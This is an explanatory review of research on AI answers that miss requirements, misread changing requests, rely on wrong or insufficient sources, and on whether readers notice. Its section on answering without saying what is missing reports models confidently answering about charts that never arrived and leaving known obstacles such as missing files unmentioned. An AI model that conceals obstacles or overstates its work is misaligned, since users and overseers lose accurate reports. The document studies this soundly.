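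Misses also seemed to bunch together in the tasks about meaning. Models met 90.6% of the individual criteria, and tasks had 6.8 criteria on average. If misses were independent, models would pass about 51% of tasks that size, but even the weakest of the 14 models passed 53%. Pass rates still dropped steeply as the number of criteria rose, from 75.7% for tasks with one to three criteria to 28.3% for those with 15 to 20. Because misses bunch, a user who finds one missed requirement is more likely to find others, and so has reason to recheck the rest before asking for a correction.

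Letting a model reason before it answers helps. It raised Qwen3.5 27B's pass rate on the format tasks from 22.3% to 37.6%, but the model generated several times as much text.

How much of the answer each requirement covers may matter more than how many requirements there are. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) had models draft documents with requirements that applied to one section ("write this section in German") or to the whole text. It scored each document by the weighted share of requirements met, which is more lenient than all-or-nothing scoring.

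| Model | Requirements tied to sections | Requirements on the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The stronger models did much worse on tasks with whole-document requirements than on tasks with section requirements, even though the whole-document tasks had roughly a tenth as many requirements. The two sets of tasks are not directly comparable, because only the section tasks came with an outline. GPT-5 nano, a small model, also did better on the whole-document tasks. Even so, a user with little time might reasonably start by checking the requirements that apply throughout, such as a ban on certain words, because a breach could be anywhere in the text.

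### Misreading and disregarding a request

A low score shows that answers broke requirements but not why. A model that writes 620 words when the limit is 500 has probably read the limit correctly but miscounted. A model that describes leave for full-time staff when the question was about part-time staff may have misread the question. The user can fix a miscount by asking for a shorter answer but may have to throw away an answer to a misread request.

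*Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) uses the term *intent hallucination* for answers that depart from the request, whether or not they are true. It distinguishes omission, in which the model ignores part of the request, from misinterpretation, in which the model responds to something the request didn't contain. The paper's benchmark, FaithQA, has 20,068 problems.

The omission problems are questions and creative writing tasks with several conditions, such as naming three European explorers who sailed round the world before the 18th century and were not born in England or Portugal. The misinterpretation problems need several documents, one of which the researchers removed. For example, a model might have to explain how one article contradicts a second but supports a third when the first is missing. The right response is to point out that the document is missing or to decline. Hao and colleagues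 ran seven models on samples of the problems and counted the answers that met every condition.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Best of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission: factual questions | 49% | 37% | 57% |
| Omission: stories | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Omission: poems | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Missing document: judge a response | 9% | 29% | 29% |
| Missing document: relate three articles | 12% | 15% | 22% |
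| Missing document: summarise three articles | 6% | 9% | 11% |

The two sets of problems differ in length and difficulty as well as in the fault they are meant to provoke, so the results do not show that misinterpretation is more common than omission. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a much newer model, reports that the model is significantly better at understanding what users intend.

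Fact-checking would have missed many of these faults. The researchers found that between 30% and 64% of GPT-4o's faulty answers to the factual questions were accurate, depending on topic and difficulty. Hao and colleagues conclude that fact-checking works less well on larger models, but GPT-4o's faulty answers were less often accurate than those of the smaller GPT-4o mini, which suggests the opposite.

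One of their examples shows how hard it can be to tell omission from a different reading. Asked for three explorers from Spain who had circumnavigated the globe, GPT-4o named Ferdinand Magellan, adding that he was born in Portugal but sailed under the Spanish flag. Hao and colleagues count this as ignoring "Spain". But the model had evidently noticed the condition and taken it to cover people who sailed for Spain, which is a defensible reading. (The answer has a plainer fault, which is that Magellan died in the Philippines before his expedition got home.)

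They also found that models often acknowledged that an answer might not fully fit the request and then gave it anyway. Some models that invented a missing article said that it was hypothetical. In those cases the model had probably understood the request well enough but disregarded part of it. Such answers are less dangerous than silent omissions if the user reads the caveat.

A system can also misread a request that resembles a familiar one. Suppose a user asks how a farmer can take one goat across a river in a boat that holds them both. The answer is to row across, but a system might give the seven crossings from the old puzzle about a wolf, a goat and a cabbage. A reader who knows the puzzle could easily accept that answer, because it is correct for the question they remember.

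*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* by Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tests something similar, using pairs of sentences instead of puzzles. Language models are often asked whether the second sentence in such a pair follows from the first. The researchers kept the pairs but changed the question. In one pair, the first passage said that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit a doe, and the second said that a female rabbit is a buck. The new question was whether the two had many words in common. The right answer is yes, although the answer to the usual question would be no.

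People mostly answered the question they were asked. Two older models, T0++ and Flan-T5, tended to do the familiar exercise instead, as did GPT-3.5 to a lesser extent. GPT-4 behaved more like the human participants, though its results varied a lot between questions. The improvement suggests that this kind of misreading was already becoming rarer in 2023, but doesn't show that it has disappeared. *Inverse IFEval (2025)* tests newer models for a related weakness, using instructions that go against conventions they learned in training.

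### Requests that change during a conversation

Benchmarks usually present a complete request, but people often supply theirs in pieces. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) studied this by splitting complete requests and revealing the parts over several turns. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) added corrections and task switches. In its scripted conversations, a user can reveal a detail late ("I am vegan"), correct one (Brooklyn, not New York) or switch to a related task (from finding a restaurant to booking it).

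The conversations were written backwards from problems with known answers, so that by the last turn the user wanted exactly what the original problem asked for. The final reply could then be scored with the original answer key. The main test included two changes of each kind, over up to seven turns.

| Task | GPT 5.5, complete request | GPT 5.5, changing request | Gemini 3.1 Pro, complete request | Gemini 3.1 Pro, changing request |
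|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 99.0% | 80.5% | 98.0% | 82.0% |
| Database queries | 80.0% | 71.0% | 75.0% | 72.0% |
| Search questions | 65.0% | 57.0% | 51.0% | 40.0% |
| Software repairs | 86.0% | 80.0% | 86.0% | 84.0% |

The maths result is the most striking, because GPT 5.5 could solve almost all of the problems when it received them whole. Most of the drop came from task switches. GPT 5.5 scored 96% with only late details, 97% with only corrections and 87.5% with only task switches. On search questions, however, late details alone lowered its score from 65% to 46%, which is below the 57% it scored when all three kinds of change occurred together. This is hard to explain as a real effect, so results from sets of 50 or 100 questions probably contain a fair amount of noise. Three other models scored zero on the software repairs with changing requests, but at least some of them had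 used up their allowance of tool calls, so these scores are weak evidence of misreading.

Tack and colleagues also tried to separate misreading a request from reading it correctly but failing to act on it. At the end of each turn in the maths conversations, they asked GPT 5.1 what the user now wanted. It was right 98% of the time in conversations with two late details, 96% with two corrections and 82% with two task switches. In another test, they restated the user's full current request at every turn. This raised GPT 5.5's score on database queries with task switches from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for complete requests. Taken at face value, these scores mean that losing track of the request explains about two-thirds of the 15-point gap, and the clutter of the earlier conversation explains the rest.

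The length of a conversation seems to matter less than changes in what the user wants. Xu and colleagues found that models met individual format requirements as often in ten-turn conversations as in four-turn ones, and followed rules from the opening message as well as they followed recent ones. Accuracy may decline in much longer conversations, as it did on a 50-turn benchmark that Xu and colleagues cite.

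Both teams used simulated users, and Tack and colleagues' simulated users announced most changes with stock phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention". Real people often change their minds without saying so clearly, which would make their wishes harder to follow. The restatement test suggests that, as a precaution, users could write out the whole request again after changing task, preferably in a new conversation. This also gives them an up-to-date list to check the answer against.

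### What the user did not say

In all these benchmarks, researchers have already decided what each request means. For example, He and colleagues avoided prompts with ambiguous intentions and had the same expert write each prompt and its criteria, so the rubric records what the "user" meant. Ambiguity is still hard to remove. Gupta and Siegel revised about 54 MultiChallenge tasks, roughly a fifth of the benchmark, to make them less ambiguous, although human reviewers had already edited them.

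Real users do not write down in advance what they mean. When they complain that the system misread them, it may have chosen one of several possible readings of the request, but not the one they had in mind. For example, if a user asks for a restaurant and mentions being vegan only after the system suggests a steakhouse, the system did not misread the request.

People also fill gaps in instructions with guesses. In one condition of their experiment, Webson and colleagues replaced the question between two sentences with an irrelevant remark, such as a complaint that inflections (grammatical word endings) are annoying. Even without a usable instruction, most participants judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, and so did the models. The researchers suggest that this habit in models is "more a feature than a bug", and a system that asked about every gap would be exhausting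 to use.

But users aren't responsible for every bad guess a system makes. The system can briefly state its assumption, or ask a question when the possible readings of a request differ enough to matter, as Anthropic wants Claude to do. In the FaithQA problems with missing documents, so much information was missing that carrying on was clearly the wrong choice.

A fair test is whether a competent colleague, given the same words and files, would have read the request as the user meant it. The manager in the invented example asked for a comparison of part-time and full-time staff, and no colleague would think that meant only full-time staff. If the manager had asked only for "a summary of our parental leave rules", a colleague might well have described the standard full-time terms, and the omission would be partly due to the wording of the request. The manager would still have to notice that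 part-time staff were missing.

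## Tests of whether systems use the right material and cover the whole question

A system can understand a request and still answer it badly because it used the wrong documents or only part of what it found. Most of the benchmarks described so far put everything the model needed into the prompt, so they can't detect these faults. Other tests withhold material or make systems search for it, then check what the answers are based on and how much of the question they cover. In these tests, systems often answered without suitable material, and often didn't warn the user.

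### How a search goes wrong

A search can fail in at least five ways. The table shows how each might look in the invented leave-policy example and what trace it would leave.

| Failure | In the example | What the manager might see |
|---|---|---|
| No search | The system answers from what it knows about parental leave in general | No sources named |
| Poor query | It searches for "full-time parental leave" | The query, if the product displays it |
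| Relevant document not found | The search returns nothing about part-time staff | Usually nothing |
| Document found but not used | It retrieves the clause about April and leaves it out of the table | Perhaps the document's name in a list of sources |
| Outdated or unauthoritative source | It uses last year's edition | The edition or date, if the reply gives it |

Products that can search the web do not always do so. In January 2026, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave ChatGPT a prompt that Wired magazine had tried shortly before, and got a response inconsistent with Wired's. Columbia Journalism Review, which published the test, reasoned that OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model so quickly, and that ChatGPT was more likely inconsistent about when it searches.

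A lack of citations is an unreliable sign that the system didn't search. Agent Ecosystem Testing, a software developer's small testing project, asked an OpenAI search model the same question about live data three times. The model gave four citations in one run and none in the other two. The programming interface showed no record of searches, so even a developer could not easily tell whether the model had searched.

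For questions about recent events, searching can matter more than the choice of model. Braintrust (2026), a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, found that models' accuracy ranged from 2.8% to 50.7% without search. When all the models received material from the same search provider, the gap between the best and worst shrank from 47.9 percentage points to 5.6.

When a system does search, its query may be poor. According to Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw*, an older OpenAI model running in 2026 added a year from its training period to its search terms. If a query for current rules includes an old year, it will tend to find old rules. A user who could see the query would notice the wrong year, but might not be able to detect the problem from the finished answer.

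The hardest failure to see is when the search misses a relevant document. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of tests organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measures this by paying people to judge which documents in a collection are relevant. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) covers 46 sets of search results from 12 teams, which assessors judged for 22 broad requests. The first 100 passages contained at most 24% of the known relevant passages, and the first 100 from a basic keyword search contained about 11%.

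Those figures are probably less bad than they look. A broad request can have several hundred relevant passages, and a list of 100 cannot contain most of them. Many passages also repeat the same facts, so a system may need only a small share of them to cover the question.

A system may find a document but not use it. OpenAI lets developers request a list of every page a search consulted, and comparing that list with the citations would show which pages went unused. Asking the model what it used is less dependable, because in the developer's tests, models frequently overstated how many sources they had cited.

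### Wrong and outdated sources

In March 2025 the Tow Center published an audit of eight AI search tools, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts that brought up the original article in the first three results of a Google search.

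Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that AI search tools answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but hedged in only 15 responses, and it never declined to answer. Paid versions gave confident but wrong answers more often than free ones. Several tools made up links or cited copies of articles on other sites.

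An answer based on a word-for-word copy can be true, but the user may have trouble judging how authoritative the source is or finding out whether the publisher has since corrected the original. Some publishers block AI companies from reading their sites, which makes the original harder to reach. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT search can't find the real news*, an earlier Tow Center study found that ChatGPT made up sources in such cases instead of saying it had no answer. Licensing agreements between publishers and AI companies did not guarantee accurate citations either.

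Few people ask a chatbot to identify an excerpt, so the 60% figure is a poor guide to how often everyday answers cite the wrong source. It is also dated, because newer models have replaced most of those in the audit. Later tests suggest that models still have trouble with search, but they use different tasks and can't show how far the error rate has fallen. For example, *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a 2026 test in which models including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro searched the web to answer fresh questions about BBC News reports in six languages. In some versions of the questions, the researchers planted a false detail and added "insufficient information to answer" as an option. Overall, the researchers found that searching agents can struggle to retrieve correct information.

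A genuine and authoritative legal source can be useless because a later decision has overruled it. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) tested AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 legal questions. In one answer, the LexisNexis tool set out the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A lawyer who looked up *Casey* would have found the test there.

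The study scored whether an answer was correct separately from whether its sources supported it. A correct answer had to be accurate and relevant to the question. If a response made no false claims but didn't answer the question, it counted as a refusal. For correct answers, the researchers checked whether the main claims cited valid sources. They defined a hallucination as an answer that was false or that cited a source that didn't support it, so a true answer could count as one. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, although LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations.

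Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI both had hallucination rates of around 17%, but Lexis+ AI was much more useful. It gave a correct and properly sourced answer to 65% of the questions, while Ask Practical Law AI either failed to answer or gave no source for its main claims on more than 60% of them.

Magesh and Surani counted an accurate answer as correct even if it addressed only part of the question, so we can learn less about coverage from their study. If a lawyer asked about two exceptions to a rule, an accurate answer that covered only one could have been counted as correct.

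### Missing material or misused material

When a search-based system gives a bad answer, the search may have failed to supply what the model needed, or the model may have misused what it got. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, developed a way to tell these failures apart. They call the retrieved material *sufficient* if it contains enough information for a definite and plausible answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

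This definition doesn't require the answer in the material to be true, so someone can judge sufficiency without knowing the right answer. But it also means that last year's leave policy counts as sufficient for a question about this year's notice period. Source fit is stricter because it also requires the material to be current and authoritative.

The researchers labelled 115 pairs of questions and material by hand, according to whether the material was sufficient to answer the question. Labels from an AI model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, matched 93% of theirs. The researchers then used the model to sort about 1,450 questions from three benchmarks in the same way. One of these, Musique, has questions that require combining facts from several passages. Although the benchmark supplies the passages, the model judged them insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

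GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro did well when the material was sufficient. When they failed, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining, so better search alone would not have removed all the errors. With insufficient material, they were still right between 35% and 62% of the time. Some of those correct answers came from training, and others could have been guesses, as with a yes-or-no question about whether the United States would see a total eclipse that year. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the system found the right source.

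Retrieved text also made the models less likely to decline.

| Model | Declined without retrieved text | Declined with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Much of this drop is intended, since a model should decline less often when the retrieved text contains the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the text was insufficient. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text may increase a model's confidence. If so, attaching a file that doesn't contain the answer could be worse than attaching nothing, because the system might otherwise have declined to answer.

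A system that declines whenever its material is insufficient also withholds answers it would have got right. The researchers therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its confidence, and had the system decline when the two together predicted an error. This raised the share of correct answers among those the system gave by 2–10%.

All of these models are now old, and the questions were mostly factual with short answers. Longer requests are harder to classify. Joren and colleagues give the example of summarising reviews of five-star hotels in Mallorca, where the material might contain reviews without saying which hotels have five stars. Their label is also all or nothing, so material that answers three of a user's four sub-questions is labelled insufficient, but the user most needs to know which sub-question it can't answer.

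### Answering without saying what is missing

The clearest way to test whether a system reports missing material is to remove that material. OpenAI did this by removing the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that its o3 model still gave confident answers about the missing charts around 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

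OpenAI's explanation is that training can reward a model for appearing to complete a task. To counter this, it gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do them. The large improvement suggests that developers can train models not to stay silent about missing material, at least in cases that resemble the training. In the missing-chart test, a user can easily discover the fault if they know that the image never arrived, but someone whose upload failed without an error message would not know.

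Newer models have not improved steadily in this respect. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the two models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

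*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses the phrase "known obstacles" in its summary of the system card. Unlike a system that overlooks a document and so can't report it, these models had encountered the obstacles but did not report them.

Users could add such an instruction themselves, for example by asking the system to list anything it couldn't open or find. This takes almost no effort and is probably worth doing, but a user's version may work less well because OpenAI tested its own wording inside its own product. A report that lists no problems also wouldn't prove that nothing was missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

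### Counting the facts an answer should contain

Researchers usually measure coverage by listing the *nuggets* a good answer contains, then scoring an answer by the share of them it includes. *FreshStack* (2025), a benchmark of technical questions, describes nuggets as core concepts or atomic facts that are essential in a response.

The TREC tests of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches before it writes, use this method. In 2025 the organisers gave teams 105 requests of two or three sentences each and allowed answers of up to 400 words. One request was about the effect of sport on society, "particularly concerning athlete compensation, inclusion, cultural influence, and the business side". It also covered how equipment, training and mindset shape athletes and the popularity of different sports. The organisers split this request into nine sub-topics.

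In the automated version of the method, several AI models extract facts, called nuggets, from every document rated as at least related to the request. Another model merges the lists and marks each nugget as *vital* if a full answer must include it or *okay* if it is helpful but not essential. An AI model then judges whether each answer contains each nugget fully, partly or not at all. In other versions, NIST assessors edit the list, and in the most manual version they also judge the answers.

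The score that the organisers prefer counts only vital nuggets that the answer contains in full:

strict vital recall = vital nuggets fully present ÷ all vital nuggets

Upadhyay and colleagues illustrate the marking with five nuggets for the request about sport.

| Nugget, in short | Importance | Sub-topic | In the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes' pay is unequal and controversial | Vital | Pay | Fully |
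| Events such as the Olympics foster national pride | Vital | Culture | Partly |
| Business interests shape pay, media rights and management | Vital | Business | Partly |
| Sport fosters social cohesion | Okay | Society | Fully |
| Big leagues profit most from broadcasting, sponsorship and merchandise | Okay | Business | Not at all |

If these five nuggets were the whole list, strict vital recall would be 1/3, or 33%. Giving half credit for partial matches would raise it to 67%. Counting only full matches across all five nuggets would give 2/5, or 40%. The organisers also calculate the share of sub-topics an answer covers, which here is two of four, or 50%. So a claim that an answer "covers 50% of the question" means little unless the researchers also state what they counted.

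The sub-topic score is lenient because one fully present nugget is enough for a sub-topic to count as covered. An answer could get full marks with a single sentence on each. That may suit someone who wants an overview, but the manager would need more than one fact about part-time staff.

TREC scores the answer's citations separately. A sentence gets 1 point if the cited passage fully supports it, 0.5 if the passage partly supports it, and 0 if the passage doesn't support it or there is no citation. Suppose a three-sentence answer has one fully supported sentence, one partly supported sentence and one with no citation. The average score is 0.75 for the two sentences with citations but only 0.5 for all three, so a user who checked only the citations would think the answer better supported than it is.

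An answer can have good citations but poor coverage. One sentence in the TREC example says that the societal impact of sport has many facets, including athletes' pay, inclusion, cultural influence and business. The assessment rated the sentence as fully supported, and the cited passage does discuss most of those things. But the sentence does little more than repeat the request, which can create an illusion of relevance.

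### How far to trust coverage scores

The quality of a nugget list depends on its source material. TREC takes its nuggets from documents in the collection, so the list can't include a fact that appears in none of the relevant documents, and an answer loses no credit for omitting it. If a document is wrong, its error may become a nugget, and an answer would then gain credit for repeating it. *FreshStack* instead uses an AI model to derive nuggets from questions and answers on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. Each list is therefore based on an answer that somebody actually gave, but that answer may also be incomplete.

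The score also depends on which points are labelled vital. In TREC's automated version, an AI model assigns those labels, and the requests are AI-written combinations of related search queries. The request about sport therefore has no real user who could say whether national pride matters to them. A low score shows that the answer lacks points that a model, sometimes corrected by an assessor, labelled vital. This is less of a problem for a request like the manager's, where the user has named the required parts.

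The scores also depend on how researchers implement the marking. *GINGER* (2025), which presents a system that builds answers from nuggets, rescored its own entries to the 2024 TREC tests and got higher scores than the official ones, although the order of the systems stayed the same.

In other comparisons too, automatic and human assessments agreed more closely on rankings than on individual judgements. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) compared fully automatic scores with mostly manual ones for 45 sets of answers on 21 topics and found a strong correlation. But when the 2024 organisers compared individual judgements about whether a citation supported a sentence, GPT-4o and human assessors chose the same label, out of three, only 56% of the time. Agreement rose to 72% when the assessors edited GPT-4o's labels instead of starting from scratch. Some of that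 rise may reflect people's reluctance to change an existing label.

In 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues compared human and AI judgements of whether retrieved passages were relevant. Both sets of judgements produced similar overall rankings of systems, but they agreed less on individual requests.

Evaluating long research reports requires a finer method that distinguishes failing to address a sub-question from answering it wrongly. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) makes this possible by automatically generating nuggets in the form of questions with answers. Chen and colleagues drew a similar distinction between missed and contradicted checks in their test with questions about photographs.

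Averages over many requests can show researchers which system tends to leave less out, but they can't show a user whether a particular answer is complete. Human and automated judges also agree least on individual requests.

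## Controlled experiments on what readers of AI answers notice

Users therefore have to notice for themselves when an answer is incomplete. To test whether they do, researchers plant a fault in an answer and record how readers respond. Readers, including doctors, often missed the faults. One pair of studies suggests that one-sided answers are easier to spot than false ones, but the studies' design probably made one-sidedness more visible than usual.

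### False answers and one-sided answers

Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024), in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, ran two studies on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They varied whether answers were true and came with a source in one study, and how many sides of a topic the answers covered, and how evenly, in the other. Each study used ten questions from TREC tests of conversational search. The researchers wrote the answers by hand, starting from GPT-3.5 summaries of relevant passages.

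Each worker read ten questions with one answer per question, so nobody could compare two versions of the same answer. Workers rated every answer on four-point scales, then explained in their own words how satisfied they were with it.

The study of false answers had 96 workers. One of its questions came from someone who wanted to combine hiking with Malbec wine. The true answer suggested Mendoza in Argentina. The false answer suggested Penedès in Catalonia and praised its Malbec, although nobody produces Malbec there. Some workers saw the false answer with a link they could open to a real page about wine tours in Penedès.

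The study of one-sided answers had 27 workers. One question was how the Watergate scandal affected President Nixon's legacy, and the answer came in three versions.

| Version | Content of the answer |
|---|---|
| Balanced | The scandal badly damaged Nixon's image, but his reputation partly recovered as people recognised his work on civil rights and diplomacy |
| Unbalanced | The scandal made him a symbol of corruption; one clause mentions that he created the Environmental Protection Agency |
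| One-sided | The scandal disgraced him and made the public more sceptical of the presidency; nothing in his favour |

Workers' ratings showed that they noticed these differences, but most of the variation in the ratings had other causes. Łajewska and colleagues called an effect small if it explained 1% to 6% of the variation and medium if it explained 6% to 14%. The effects were medium for ratings of how diverse an answer was and how openly it set out different viewpoints, and small for ratings of balance.

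In the other study, whether an answer was true barely affected workers' ratings of its factual correctness. The paper's text reports no statistically significant effect, but its results table gives p = 0.014, which is below the study's threshold of 0.05. The table lists no effect size for this comparison, but with 960 ratings, that p-value corresponds to about half a percent of the variation, which is less than a "small" effect.

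The result could also be due to chance. It is the only one of nine tests in that part of the table with a p-value below 0.05. The researchers recruited 60 of the 96 workers after seeing that their first results lacked statistical power, and adding participants after looking at the data makes false positives more likely. Either way, workers were very poor at telling true answers from false ones, and missing or unsuitable sources made no detectable difference to how accurate workers thought an answer was.

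The effect of an answer's truth on the ratings varied significantly from one question to another, so some of the errors may have been fairly easy to notice. But workers who said they knew a topic well were no better at telling true answers from false ones.

### Is missing content easier to see than false content?

Łajewska and colleagues conclude that users detect incomplete answers more easily than false ones. This is surprising, because research on omission neglect suggests that people overlook what a single description leaves out. The way the studies presented the faults raises more serious doubts than the small sample does, since the smaller study found the clearer effect.

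The rating questions were about diversity and balance, which prompts readers to think about other viewpoints, much as the full list of features did in Sanbonmatsu and colleagues' car experiment. Workers in the other study were also prompted, because they had to rate factual correctness, so comparing this study with that one is fair in this respect. But both studies measured only what people notice when prompted.

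The researchers also filtered the one-sided answers. They had doctoral students read up on the topics of 12 initial questions and rate the different versions of the answers. They then dropped one question because its balanced answer didn't seem diverse enough, and another because its one-sided answer seemed too balanced. For the remaining questions, an informed reader could see the difference between the balanced and one-sided answers. The paper describes no similar filter for the false answers.

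One-sidedness can also show in the wording. The one-sided Watergate answer calls the affair "disgraceful" and includes nothing positive about Nixon, so a reader might sense a slant without knowing that his reputation later recovered. By contrast, the Penedès answer looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where Malbec comes from. Readers can also sometimes spot a gap by comparing the answer with the question. Another question in the study asked for the pros and cons of labelling genetically modified food, so anyone can see that an answer with only pros is incomplete.

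Many omissions don't make an answer look slanted. For example, an answer about a wasp sting can omit the signs of an allergic reaction without being one-sided. The study therefore supports the narrower conclusion that people can often notice one-sidedness when asked about it.

Workers also read ten answers that varied in completeness, which may have made gaps easier to notice than in a single answer. But the answers were about different topics, so comparing them probably helped less than comparing two answers to the same question would have.

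In the study of false answers, 156 of the workers' 960 comments mentioned missing or incomplete information, even though the researchers had not set out to remove anything and the rating questions were about accuracy. This may be the best evidence in the paper that people notice gaps without prompting, although nobody checked whether the gaps were real. Only 60 of the 156 comments came with a low satisfaction rating, so most workers who mentioned a gap were still satisfied.

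Workers in the other study rated 180 unbalanced or one-sided answers. Their comments mentioned a lack of diversity 64 times, bias 25 times and imbalance 22 times. These 111 mentions could cover at most 111 of the flawed answers, so at least 69 drew no such comment, even though workers had just rated the answers for diversity and balance.

These results are compatible with Gehlbach and colleagues' finding that participants felt just as well informed after reading half the arguments as after reading all of them. A reader can see that a text gives only one side and still think it says enough.

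### Doctors reviewing AI drafts

Professionals should be better than crowd workers at noticing omissions, because they know what a good answer contains. Biro and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area. According to the PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the replies contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The researchers checked whether the physicians' edits corrected them.

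On average, the 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. For each of these drafts, at least 13 physicians missed the fault. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

Counting edits may slightly understate what the physicians noticed, since some may have seen a fault and thought it too minor to change. But it does measure whether the fault would have reached patients, which is what matters to them.

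*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians in this experiment caught omissions about as often as objective errors. That fits neither the prediction that omissions are harder to notice than errors nor the finding that crowd workers spot one-sidedness more easily. But the experiment used only four faulty drafts, so the comparison depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. For example, a doctor would notice a missing warning about chest pain more easily than a slightly wrong date, but less easily than a tenfold overdose.

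Even if doctors catch omissions and false statements equally well, most of the errors they miss may be omissions, because AI systems produce more of them. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI scribes, which draft medical notes from recorded consultations. Omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors in these audits. If a scribe made 70 omissions and 30 false statements, and doctors caught a third of each, about 47 omissions and 20 false statements would remain.

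Reviewers may do better when they are looking for omissions and have the source beside them. In a small study reported in *CARE* (2026), three clinicians compared AI summaries with their sources and highlighted important sentences that the summaries had left out. Without the aid being tested, they found 50.4% of the omissions. The clinicians were also co-authors of the paper, and three people are too few to show how well clinicians in general would do.

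The clinicians also edited the summaries, but their edits lowered the omission rate by only about 12 percentage points, according to an automated assessment by GPT-5. They may have decided that some of the missing information wasn't worth adding.

Good experiments on omissions may be scarce partly because omissions are hard to plant. Fox and colleagues made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a medical note, and only 71 passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or because the note no longer read naturally, which could give readers a clue that they wouldn't get from a real omission.

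Fox and colleagues mainly tested whether AI models could do the checking. They gave models pairs of notes that differed by one fault and measured how often the models scored the faulty note lower, where guessing would give 50%. Across eight versions of the check, the models did so for 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of pairs with an omission. The researchers suggest that this gap is specific to AI judges, though their evidence about human reviewers comes from Biro and colleagues' four drafts. If a user asks a second chatbot whether anything is missing and it finds nothing, that is weak evidence that the answer is complete.

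### What makes people check, and whether it helps

Readers who don't notice a fault may still find it by checking. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied this with 199 people, who each answered six multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. Participants could ask the chatbot more, search Google or use any other source, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. The experiment also varied the chatbot's tone, with some participants seeing a neutral chatbot and others a warm one that used emojis and began with "Amazing question!"

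The researchers designed questions that chatbots tend to get wrong, either because the chatbots miss details or because sources conflict. In at least three cases, the chatbot's wrong answer had some basis in fact but missed a condition in the question.

| Question, in short | Wrong answer | Condition it missed | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the most forest per person | French Guiana | It is a territory, not a country | Suriname, at the time |
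| Year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right | 2000 | Estonia's law that year did not call it a basic human right | 2009 |
| Single man-eating animal that has killed the most people | *Anopheles* mosquito | Mosquitoes spread disease but do not eat people | The Champawat tigress |

Someone who looked up French Guiana would confirm that it is extremely forested. To catch the error, they would have to reread the question and notice the word "country". The researchers did not report separately on such errors, so the results below also cover answers that were simply false.

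Most participants either checked every answer or checked none. On all six questions, 82 visited ordinary websites, while 63 never did and 54 did so on some questions. When asked afterwards how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, however, 115 said they checked only under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Some of them may have meant other kinds of checking, but people may also overestimate how selective they are.

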